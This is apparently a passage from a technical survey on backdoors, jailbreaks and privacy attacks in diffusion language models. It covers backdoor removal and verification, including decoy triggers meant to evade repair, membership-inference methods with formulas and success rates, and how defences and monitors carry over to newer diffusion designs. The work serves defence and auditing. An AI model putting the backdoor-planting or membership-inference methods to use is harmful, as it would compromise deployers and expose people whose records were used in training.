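Here $\bar d_a^{(\ell)}$ and $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ are the average changes in unit $\ell$ on prompts that contain the trigger for $b$. When the distance was small, removing $a$ usually disabled $b$ as well. Ranking the removals by distance gave a similar order to ranking them by the remaining backdoor success, with average correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

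This measure helps explain the results, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor cannot use it to certify a repair. Calculating it requires the trigger for $b$ and a successful removal of $b$ to compare against, and the defender has neither.

The study does not show whether removing one backdoor would affect others in the same way in a masked diffusion model. BadDLM and ShadowMask alter the masking during training, and the network learns to use context on both sides. These differences could change how much two backdoors share inside the model. Researchers could test this by planting several backdoors in LLaDA, removing one with self-distillation and checking whether the others still work.

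### Checking the repaired model

A success rate of 0% on a known trigger is good evidence about that trigger in the conditions tested, but it does not rule out a low success rate. If none of 100 triggered prompts produces the payload, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 50 such prompts would have a 78% chance of activating the payload at least once, if the attempts were independent.

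If no triggered prompt activates the backdoor during testing, the upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts tested, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 triggered prompts with no successes. That effort is easier to justify for a payload that deletes files than for one that mentions a brand.

The result is even weaker evidence about other triggers. An attacker could plant an obvious trigger as a decoy and a subtler one for real use, so that the defender finds the decoy, removes it and stops looking. A clean result on the decoy would be accurate even if the subtler trigger still worked.

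A useful check of a repaired text model would cover the following:

1. Test the known trigger at the start, middle and end of prompts, on the topics where it worked before the repair. Include spelling variants, related words and parts of a longer trigger.

2. Run the same prompts without the trigger, on the model before and after repair. This separates a surviving backdoor from ordinary errors and shows whether refusals have changed.

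3. Start some answers with a few words of the payload already in place, and vary the number of steps and the block length. These tests matter most for infilling services and published weights.

4. Repeat the search for one-word triggers, comparing the repaired model with a trusted base model if one is available. A new suspect should go through the same confirmation as the original trigger.

5. Plant a harmless test backdoor in a copy of the compromised model, with a different trigger and payload. Apply the planned repair to the copy without using the test trigger, then check whether the test backdoor still works.

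The fifth test measures how far a repair reaches beyond the trigger it targets. If the test backdoor survives, the deployer should assume that an unknown one could too. If it disappears, that is encouraging, but Bouger and colleagues' fixed sentences show that a different payload might still have survived. Using several test backdoors, including at least one with a fixed command, would be more informative.

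The repaired model should also keep its prompt check, but the threshold needs to be reset on clean prompts because the repair changes the predictions that UNMASK uses. Developers have reason to repeat the tests after later fine-tuning, since neither Wan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report whether a removed backdoor can return after further training.

Even a thorough check is not enough for some uses, such as a coding agent that can delete files or read passwords, because a single surviving trigger can cause serious harm. If a deployer has confirmed a deliberate backdoor in such a model, it is better to replace the model when a trustworthy alternative exists. Until then, the deployer can limit the damage, even from undiscovered triggers, by requiring approval for destructive commands and keeping passwords out of the agent's reach.

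## Measuring what a model reveals about its fine-tuning data

A model with no backdoor can still reveal which texts its developer used for fine-tuning. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text, or a close copy, tests whether the developer trained on it. The attacker learns nothing else, but that fact alone can be sensitive. If a developer trained only on letters from participants in a drug trial, anyone holding one of a patient's routine letters could learn that the patient took part.

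### Why free choice of blanks helps the attacker

Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training texts, and usually somewhat better at predicting similar texts. The attacker looks for the extra improvement on the training texts.

An attacker can choose which tokens to mask in a masked diffusion model, whereas a left-to-right model predicts each token from only one context, the tokens before it. In a ten-token sentence, a masked diffusion model can predict any token from 512 different combinations of the other nine, some of which include later tokens.

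The membership signal depends heavily on which tokens are masked. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried 100 random masks on each text. Changing the mask moved the signal by about 0.10, while the average gap between training texts and other texts was only about 0.06. A test with a single random mask can therefore easily miss a text that the model has memorised.

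### Three studies of fine-tuned models

The three main studies all use MIMIR, a benchmark with documents from six sources, including ArXiv, GitHub and Wikipedia. For each source, the researchers fine-tuned a separate model on 1,000 documents, then tried to distinguish those documents from others from the same source. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training set. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

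Chen and colleagues presented their attack, SAMA, at ICLR 2026. The attacker needs both the fine-tuned model and its base checkpoint to return probabilities for any blanks the attacker chooses, but does not need the weights. SAMA first masks 5% of the text and raises the share to 50% over 16 steps. At each step, it draws 128 groups of ten blanks and counts the groups that the fine-tuned model predicts better than the base model does.

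Counting groups keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the score. Large improvements in prediction often reflect a text's subject matter rather than its presence in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on ArXiv, for example, the word "Background" became much easier to predict, but by nearly the same amount in texts the model had been fine-tuned on and texts it had not. SAMA's mean AUROC on LLaDA was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the best of twelve older attacks. Most of the older attacks scored close to 0.5, the level expected from random guessing, so a developer who used a test designed for left-to-right models could wrongly conclude that nothing leaks.

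*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, May 2026) studies an attacker with white-box access to a model of 0.6 billion parameters. The attacker measures 46 properties of the model's behaviour at four masking rates and trains a classifier on them. The classifier reached a mean AUROC of 0.878 when trained on texts whose membership in the fine-tuning data was known, and 0.858 when trained using three surrogate models that the attacker had fine-tuned. The surrogates' training texts came from the same six sources as the test texts, so the second result does not show how well the attack works with unrelated data.

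Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, reduced the cost to three runs of the network per text. The first run uses the base model to find the 64 tokens that are hardest to predict. The program masks all 64 together, then runs the fine-tuned model and the base model once each:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i\in S}\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{p_i^{\text{tuned}}}{p_i^{\text{base}}},\,-\log 1.5,\,\log 1.5\right)$$

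Here $S$ is the set of masked positions, and $p_i$ is the probability each model gives the true token. Suppose the base model gives a drug name a probability of 0.02 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.2. The raw value would be 2.3, but the cap reduces it to log 1.5, or about 0.41. Removing the cap lowered the mean AUROC on LLaDA from 0.902 to 0.817.

Hard tokens are informative because the model gives easy tokens a probability near 1 whether or not it has seen the text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in left-to-right models, where memorisation is clearest at the positions the model predicts wrongly.

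| Attack | Model | Mean AUROC | Training texts found at a 1% false-positive rate | Masked inputs or network runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMA, as run by Chen and colleagues | LLaDA / Dream | 0.81 / 0.74 | 16% / 10% | 32 runs |
| SAMA, as run by Jun and No | LLaDA / Dream | 0.819 / 0.851 | 26% / 29% | 32 runs |
| Shailesh K, known members | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 0.878 | 27% | 32 masked inputs |
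| Shailesh K, surrogate models | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 0.858 | 20% | 32 masked inputs |
| JUMP | LLaDA / Dream | 0.902 / 0.942 | 47% / 55% | 3 runs |
| JUMP without the base checkpoint | LLaDA / Dream | 0.609 / 0.638 | 3% / 3% | 16 runs |

JUMP took 0.18 seconds per text, compared with 1.86 for SAMA, but it also needs a small selector, which took 27 minutes to train on four graphics processors and can be reused. A version without the selector scored 0.868 on LLaDA and 0.940 on Dream.

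Jun and No's controls suggest that the number of masks matters less than Chen and colleagues' argument implies. One random mask of 64 tokens, with the same cap, scored 0.817 on LLaDA, almost equal to SAMA's 0.819 with 16 masks. Most of JUMP's further gain came from choosing the right tokens to mask, which a left-to-right model does not allow.

### What the figures mean for one person's record

At a false-positive rate of 1%, JUMP found 47% of LLaDA's training documents, and at 0.1% it found 23%. An AUROC of 0.902 therefore does not mean that an attacker can identify 90% of the records, and a record that the attack does not flag may still have been in the training set.

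How much an attacker learns from a flag depends on what they already knew. The table applies the formula used for backdoor alarms to the LLaDA results at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Chance of membership before the test | After a flag, with the base checkpoint | After a flag, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 73% |
| 10% | 84% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.3% |

An employer who already suspects that a particular employee's file was used in fine-tuning could become nearly certain by testing it, but someone who tests a whole city's records to find the few that were used would mostly get false alarms.

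Detection rates also differ widely between kinds of text, which averages don't show. At the same false-positive rate, JUMP found 80% of the Wikipedia documents in LLaDA's training set but only 10% of those from HackerNews, a discussion forum.

### What the base checkpoint adds

A word can have a low probability because it is unusual or because the model has never seen the text. The base checkpoint lets the attacker separate these causes, since both models give an unusual word a low probability. When Jun and No kept JUMP's 64 positions but used only the fine-tuned model's probabilities, the mean AUROC on LLaDA fell from 0.902 to 0.562. Their separate method for attackers without the base checkpoint, which compares the true word with the model's alternatives, reached only 0.609.

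In JUMP, a related checkpoint is a poor substitute for the exact base model. With LLaDA's chat version instead, the attack had an AUROC of 0.695 and found 7% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate. But Chen and colleagues saw only a small drop when they made the same substitution in SAMA on ArXiv documents, so a developer cannot count on the mismatch for protection.

Keeping the base model's name secret is also weak protection, because there are few open diffusion models of this size and an attacker can try each one. A base checkpoint that has never left the developer's servers is a more serious obstacle, although better attacks may overcome it. Eight of Shailesh K's measurements use only the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and these reached 0.843 with surrogate models. The attacker would still need a similar model to train the surrogates. Shailesh K's models had probably also memorised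 more, since even the simplest loss-based attack scored 0.65 to 0.71 on them.

### Protections and their cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results, a training method $A$ must satisfy

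$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

In differential privacy, a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. An attack with a false-positive rate of $f$ can identify a given training record with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}f+\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $f$ at 1%, the limit is about 2.7%. With $\varepsilon=10$, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees almost nothing and any protection has to be shown by testing.

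The usual training method limits each record's effect on an update and adds random noise. To make this practical, Chen and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter, as did Jun and No. The adapter's size depends on a number called its rank. The table gives Jun and No's results for LLaDA on ArXiv documents. Perplexity is measured on texts outside the training set, and lower is better.

| Training | JUMP's AUROC | Training texts found at a 1% false-positive rate | Perplexity |
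|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.938 | 53.9% | 4.74 |
| Adapter, rank 1024 | 0.675 | 6.6% | 4.66 |
| Adapter, rank 256 | 0.588 | 2.6% | 4.71 |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 0.512 | 0.7% | 5.22 |
| Adapter, rank 1024, ε = 20 | 0.520 | 1.4% | 7.05 |
| Adapter, rank 1024, ε = 10 | 0.514 | 1.3% | 7.89 |
| Adapter, rank 1024, ε = 1 | 0.502 | 1.2% | 18.67 |

The adapter of rank 256 offers the best trade-off between privacy and quality here. It removed most of the measured leakage and predicted new text slightly better than full fine-tuning did. The noise needed for $\varepsilon=1$ quadrupled the perplexity, but $\varepsilon=1$ is the only setting in the table with a useful formal limit on leakage. That limit is approximate, because Jun and No say their privacy accounting is not a certified guarantee.

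Adapters offered a worse trade-off in Chen and colleagues' tests on the same source. A rank of 256 cut SAMA's AUROC from 0.850 to 0.528, but perplexity was 13.27, compared with 13.33 before fine-tuning and 12.04 after full fine-tuning. Leakage was low because the model had learned little from the fine-tuning data. Developers should therefore always report leakage alongside the benefit of fine-tuning.

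Training for fewer epochs involves the same trade-off. On LLaDA, JUMP's mean AUROC was 0.526 after one pass over the data, 0.732 after two and 0.902 after up to four. But one pass gave only 2% of the longest training's improvement on new text, and two passes gave 27%. Even a single pass is not always safe. When Jun and No trained a model once on 6,000 documents from all six sources, the AUROC was 0.747.

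Chen and colleagues also tested two cheaper measures:

- Temperature scaling flattens the probabilities that the model returns. At a temperature of 1.2, SAMA's AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.831. At 1.5 it fell to 0.776, a setting that Chen and colleagues say severely degrades the generated text.
- SOFT, a method that paraphrases the most memorable training texts, lowered the AUROC to 0.499 with no change in perplexity. This would be an excellent result, but it needs repeating. About 85% of the data stayed unchanged, so it is unclear why the attack failed on those texts too. The perplexity figure also matches the one for training texts, which says little about performance on new ones.

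No published work has tested withholding token probabilities as a defence for diffusion language models. It would block all three attacks as designed, and Shailesh K lists attacks that use only generated text as an open problem. Developers cannot withhold probabilities once they publish a model's weights. Even when an infilling service returns only words, a customer can still compare them with the original text.

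Another untested option is to fine-tune on synthetic text. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) describes a way to generate text from differentially private numerical summaries of private documents. Text made only from those summaries keeps the same privacy guarantee, and so would a model trained on it. The model's loss in quality would need to be measured for each use.

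### An audit before release

1. Set aside comparable records at random before training, and do not use them to choose the final checkpoint. As with backdoor alarms, 1,000 of them are too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% well. In one of Jun and No's tests of that size, the share of training texts found was 10%, but the plausible range ran from 1% to 53%. A set of 10,000 would be much more reliable.

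2. Check that the two groups of records are alike. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the words of each text and never queried the model. It still scored 0.656 on GitHub files, so part of any attack's score there could come from differences between the groups.

3. Run JUMP with the exact base checkpoint and full probabilities, even if users will get less. At the published speed, testing 20,000 records takes about an hour once the selector is trained.

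4. Report the share of training records found at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, separately for each kind of record. AUROC is useful for comparing versions of a model, but it can look modest while the attack identifies some records with near certainty. If one person has several records, keep them all on the same side of the split and score them together.

5. For published weights or an infilling service, blank out names, account numbers and other private details, and count how often the model restores them exactly. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) shows why exact matches matter. With random blanks, a fine-tuned LLaDA restored 56% of the hidden tokens but only 0.37% of whole snippets, because the visible words made many tokens easy to guess.

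6. Run the infilling test on the held-out records too. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model can reproduce predictable text it never saw, so only a higher rate on training records is evidence of memorisation.

7. Repeat the tests after adding any protection, and measure performance on the intended task at the same time.

The planned release determines which result should decide the matter.

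| What outsiders can reach | Result to use | Published rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or probabilities, with a public base checkpoint | JUMP with the exact base | 47% on LLaDA, 55% on Dream |
| Weights or probabilities, with only a related checkpoint | JUMP with the closest public model, plus the exact-base result as a warning | 2% to 7% on LLaDA |
| Weights or probabilities, with no related checkpoint | JUMP without a base, plus the exact-base result as a warning | 3% on both |
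| Generated text only | No tested method, so use the exact-base result as a cautious guide | Unknown |

If the base checkpoint is public, an attacker can run the same test as the developer. A developer who then finds a high rate should retrain with a smaller adapter or with differential privacy before release, because no one can recall copies of published weights. A low rate is weaker evidence, since JUMP found nearly twice as many of the training texts as SAMA did on the same models. For medical or other highly sensitive records, a formal privacy limit with a small $\varepsilon$ is safer than a good score against today's attacks. If that limit reduces quality too much, the developer should keep the model private.

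## Checking whether a defence carries over to other diffusion designs

Most of the defences described so far have published results only on masked diffusion models of about 8 billion parameters. Newer systems write in blocks, start from random words, revise what they have written, or add noise to numbers that represent words. UNMASK still works on the small version of LLaDA2.0, which keeps the mask token. It cannot run unchanged on Google's DiffusionGemma or NVIDIA's Sigma, because neither uses a mask token.

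### Writing in blocks

LLaDA2.0 and DiffusionGemma finish one block of text before starting the next, so a check before the first denoising step covers only the start of the answer. UNMASK examines 128 answer positions, half of one DiffusionGemma block. It could miss a payload that begins at token 300, unless the trigger also changes the start of the answer. The defender could repeat the check at the start of every block and treat the finished blocks as part of the prompt. A 1,000-token answer would then need four checks with 256-token blocks, or 32 checks with 32-token blocks.

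Blocks also limit when a defence can repair an answer. DiffuGuard makes its repair by refilling part of the first finished block. In DiffusionGemma, a finished block becomes fixed context for the next one, so the repair has to happen before the next block starts. Otherwise, the provider must discard everything written after the repaired block.

The one direct test of whether a defence carries over is encouraging. Wang and colleagues planted eight ShadowMask backdoors in the small LLaDA2.0, and UNMASK caught practically every triggered prompt at a 5% false-positive rate. The best of the adapted baseline defences caught 65%. After removal, the average quality rating fell slightly, from 4.05 to 3.93. The test covered only one attack and did not include the 100-billion-parameter version.

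### Starting from random words

*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced Google's open diffusion model in June. The model has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Google made it by retraining Gemma 4, a left-to-right model.

DiffusionGemma's noise consists of ordinary tokens. Thakoor explains that training replaces tokens with others drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000, and that generation starts from 256 random tokens. The documentation for SGLang, a program that serves language models, lists the model as having no mask token. Because no mask token marks the gaps, DiffusionGemma has to infer which tokens are noise.

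A random starting block can contain a word of compliance by chance. With a list of 32 single-token words, the length Bach and colleagues used, about 3% of starting blocks would contain at least one. A single planted token can weaken LLaDA's refusals, but the effect should be much smaller in DiffusionGemma because any word in its training inputs could be noise. A refusal test should still repeat each request with several random starts.

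The prompt never contains noise. The network processes it once, from left to right, and stores the results for every later step to use. The stored result for each prompt word depends only on that word and the ones before it. Each word in the answer block can depend on the whole prompt and on the other words in the block.

Within the current block, any word can change. At each step, the sampler ranks the 256 predictions from most to least certain and accepts them until their combined uncertainty passes a limit. It then puts new random words in the other positions. Acceptance lasts only one step, because the network predicts every position again at the next. Through self-conditioning, the network also receives a numerical summary of its previous predictions, so changing the visible words does not erase everything carried over from earlier steps.

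This sampler would disrupt RAEC, which commits a refusal word when the probability of refusal stays high enough. The word could disappear one step later unless RAEC inserted it again at every step. RAEC also acts on the first eight steps, which are a small part of a 128-step answer but two-thirds of the roughly 12 steps that DiffusionGemma averages per block.

Masked models can revise their text too. *SetCommit* (2026) describes a sampler that sets how much the number of blanks must fall at each step. If the number must fall by four, the sampler can fill six blanks and turn two words it filled earlier back into blanks.

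### What Google has published about DiffusionGemma's safety

Thakoor's benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, but not refusals. Google reports its safety results in the model card *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, which covers automated and human testing without safety filters. The card describes "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals, but gives no figures and does not mention tests that start from a partly written answer.

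According to its model card, DiffusionGemma is much safer than Gemma 3. A comparison with Gemma 4 would be more useful because it would show whether converting the model to diffusion weakened its refusals. The card also refers to results "across all model sizes", but DiffusionGemma comes in only one size, so some of the wording may describe the wider Gemma family.

A deployer can make the missing comparison by running the same harmful requests on both models. DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right as well as by diffusion, and Thakoor suggests that a service could choose the mode for each request, so tests of refusals and backdoors should cover both modes.

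### Continuous diffusion

Continuous diffusion represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gradually adds noise to those numbers, as image models do with pixels. Dieleman (2026) writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* that researchers almost abandoned this approach for language after 2023 but have recently returned to it. One possible reason they turned away is that an early model, Plaid, trained 64 times less efficiently than a left-to-right model.

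In October, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, introduced Sigma, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters and public weights. Sigma represents each word with 16 numbers. If $e$ is the clean embedding, the noisy version at time $t$ is

$$z_t=\alpha_t e+\sigma_t\epsilon,\qquad \alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, $\alpha_t$ is the strength of the word and $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the noise. The sampler starts from pure noise and adjusts all 32 positions of a block together. It commits no words until the block is complete, when it picks the most likely token for each position. Those tokens become fixed context.

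In a continuous diffusion model, a tester who wants to plant a word partway through denoising has to plant its embedding, and can do so at any strength. An attacker with the weights could also slightly shift the embeddings at many positions. Gradient-based search works much better with small shifts like these than with whole-word swaps, so continuous models may be easier to attack this way.

Defences that use token probabilities have a better chance of carrying over to Sigma. At every step, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, then uses these probabilities to calculate an average embedding. A defender could therefore compare the probabilities of refusal and compliance words before the sampler has chosen any text.

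Other continuous models may not offer this. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* (2026) describes models that generate embeddings and then decode them into tokens. A defender would have to run the decoder on unfinished embeddings, and its output might be unreliable.

Sigma also uses classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation that makes one prediction with the context and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. This could strengthen either a refusal or the effect of a trigger, so deployers should test with the guidance setting that users will get.

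### The assumptions behind the defences

The published defences rely on five main assumptions:

1. The model has a mask token. UNMASK, DiSP and DiffuGuard's repair all blank out tokens.
2. The defender can blank a prompt token and have the model predict it. UNMASK uses this to judge whether a word fits its context.
3. The first step starts from an empty answer. UNMASK and self-distillation both use predictions from this state.
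4. Committed tokens stay in place. RAEC needs its refusal word to remain.
5. The defender can read token probabilities. UNMASK, RAEC and the leakage test JUMP all depend on them.

In the table, "tested" means a published experiment on the design supports the answer, "expected" means the answer follows from how the design works, and "unknown" means neither published experiments nor the design settle the answer.

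| Assumption | LLaDA2.0 | Masked model with a revising sampler | DiffusionGemma | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mask token exists | Yes (tested on the small version) | Yes (expected) | No (expected) | No (expected) |
| Prompt tokens can be blanked and predicted | Yes (tested on the small version) | Yes (expected) | No (expected) | No (expected) |
| The first step starts from an empty answer | Yes for the first block (tested on the small version) | Yes (expected) | No, from random words (expected) | No, from random numbers (expected) |
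| Committed tokens stay | Yes in finished blocks (expected), unknown in the current one | No (expected) | No in the current block (tested), yes in finished ones (expected) | Yes, but only once a block is finished (expected) |
| Token probabilities are readable | Yes (tested on the small version) | Yes (expected) | Yes (tested) | Yes (expected) |

A defence can sometimes be adapted to a model that doesn't meet all its assumptions. A2D teaches a masked model to predict the end-of-text token at every blank in a harmful answer. DiffusionGemma's training loss covers all 256 positions, so an adapted version of A2D could also teach the model to overwrite the visible harmful words. This might protect against planted text better than the original does, but someone would have to train and test it. Recovery alignment should also be adaptable, since it scores the finished answer and needs only a contaminated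 starting state.

The last row has the strongest support for DiffusionGemma. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that limiting the information passed between steps to the eight most likely tokens at each position did not reduce performance. It also reports that DiffusionGemma's written reasoning was about as useful to a monitor as Gemma 4's. A monitor that checks unfinished answers should read the likely tokens instead of the visible block, which is partly random words.

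Even when a defence can read a model's probabilities, they still need calibration for each task. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found that DiffusionGemma's confidence helped separate right from wrong answers in mathematics (AUROC 0.749) but did no better than guessing on factual questions.

### Replacing "mask this prompt token"

UNMASK multiplies a word's influence on the answer by its independence from the rest of the prompt. It measures both by masking the word, so applying it to DiffusionGemma would require another way to measure each.

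For influence, the defender could replace prompt token $i$ with a random word, repeat this with $R$ different words, and average the predictions:

$$\bar p_j^{(-i)}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}p_j\big(x^{\,i\to w_r},\,z_r\big)$$

Here $x^{\,i\to w_r}$ is the prompt with word $w_r$ in position $i$, $z_r$ is a random starting block, and $p_j$ is the prediction for answer position $j$. The defender would average the predictions for the original prompt over the same starting blocks, to avoid mistaking differences between blocks for the word's influence. The rest of the formula could stay the same.

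Replacing a word with another would still remove a one-word trigger, but it would no longer measure the effect of a missing word. If "cake" is masked in a request for a cake recipe, the model can infer that the missing word is some kind of food. If "gravel" replaces "cake", the request becomes a different and very strange one. Even replacing "the" might confuse the sentence enough to change the answer. Ordinary words would therefore tend to get higher influence scores, and the alarm threshold would have to rise.

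The substitute also requires more computation. With five random words per position, a 67-token prompt needs 340 runs of the network, about 28 times as many as DiffusionGemma uses on average for a whole block of text.

For independence, the defender could use DiffusionGemma's left-to-right mode. One run over the prompt gives the probability of every word based on the words before it, but ignores the words after it. This loss matters most at the start of a prompt. The example below reuses the invented values from the earlier cake recipe and keeps influence the same to isolate the loss.

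| First word of the prompt | Influence | Score with context on both sides | Score with earlier context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| "Cake" | 2 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

If nothing informative comes before either word, that word is as likely with context as without, so its independence is 0.5. The trigger used to score about 400 times as high as "cake" but now scores about twice as high, so a threshold that catches the trigger could easily flag ordinary requests that begin with an important word.

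Another option is to copy the prompt into the answer block and see which words the network would replace. This uses context on both sides of each word, and an out-of-place trigger might look like noise. However, the word stays visible during the check, so the result would show whether the network keeps it rather than how well the context predicts it. A backdoored model may also have learned to keep its own trigger.

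No published work appears to test either substitute. Zhai and colleagues released backdoored checkpoints for LLaDA and Dream, so a defender would first have to plant a known backdoor in a copy of DiffusionGemma. Google's fine-tuning recipe runs on two A100 GPUs, so a small team could do this.

### Whether revision helps or weakens refusals

A simple model shows how the chance of rescuing a bad start combines with the risk of losing a refusal. Suppose that at each step a harmful draft becomes safe with probability $a$, and a safe draft becomes harmful with probability $b$. If a share $h_0$ of drafts is harmful at the start, the share after $n$ steps is

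$$h_n=\pi+(h_0-\pi)(1-a-b)^n,\qquad \pi=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a=0.2$, $b=0.02$ and 12 steps, drafts that start harmful end harmful 14% of the time, and those that start safe end harmful 9% of the time. If words could never change, the figures would be 100% and 0%. If a jailbreak swapped the two probabilities, drafts that start safe would end harmful 86% of the time, so a safe first step would offer very little protection.

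Real drafts do not follow such fixed probabilities, but DiffusionGemma does change its answers. In one of Thakoor's examples, a puzzle about a frog, it first predicted "Yes", then changed this to "No" as it generated the explanation. Across 600 answers, Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 cases in which the sampler withdrew a token it had accepted, with at least one in 380 of the answers. They call DiffusionGemma a masked model, contrary to Google's report, but this does not affect the count, which comes from the sampler's decisions. Their prompts covered mathematics, code, facts, general instructions and structured data, so the results do not show how often a refusal disappears.

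Ordinary self-correction may not restore a refusal, because random-word training teaches the network to replace words that do not fit, and a fluent sentence of agreement fits its surroundings well. Later reinforcement learning may help because it uses the model's own drafts, but Thakoor lists only general goals for it, such as helpfulness, mathematics and coding.

Masked models provide some evidence that revision designed for safety can help. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* reports that its defence cut the success rate of a prefix attack on LLaDA from 32.7% to 0.7%. Against DIJA, an attack that places fixed text between the blanks, the rate fell only from 85.5% to 63.4%. The defence combines remasking with steering, so these figures do not isolate the effect of remasking.

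*The Tokens Strike Back* similarly found that its own revision method gave limited protection against DIJA. It tests DiffuGuard separately with repairs that can change the attacker's text and with repairs limited to positions that began blank. This distinction matters for infilling services because the sampler normally has to leave the customer's text unchanged, including any part an attacker wrote.

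We don't yet know whether ordinary revision undoes safe early steps. *Re-Mask and Redirect* uses a trajectory attack to show that outside interference can defeat safety training, but it doesn't show that a normal sampler would do the same.

A deployer can measure both effects by having a judge label the network's most likely text at every step as a refusal, compliance or neither. For DiffusionGemma, the tester should test planted text both by inserting it once, to see whether the model can recover, and by restoring it after every step, to imitate an infilling service. Either way, the tester has to change the self-conditioning to match the planted text. Otherwise, the model will still receive its earlier predictions and may seem better at recovering than it is.
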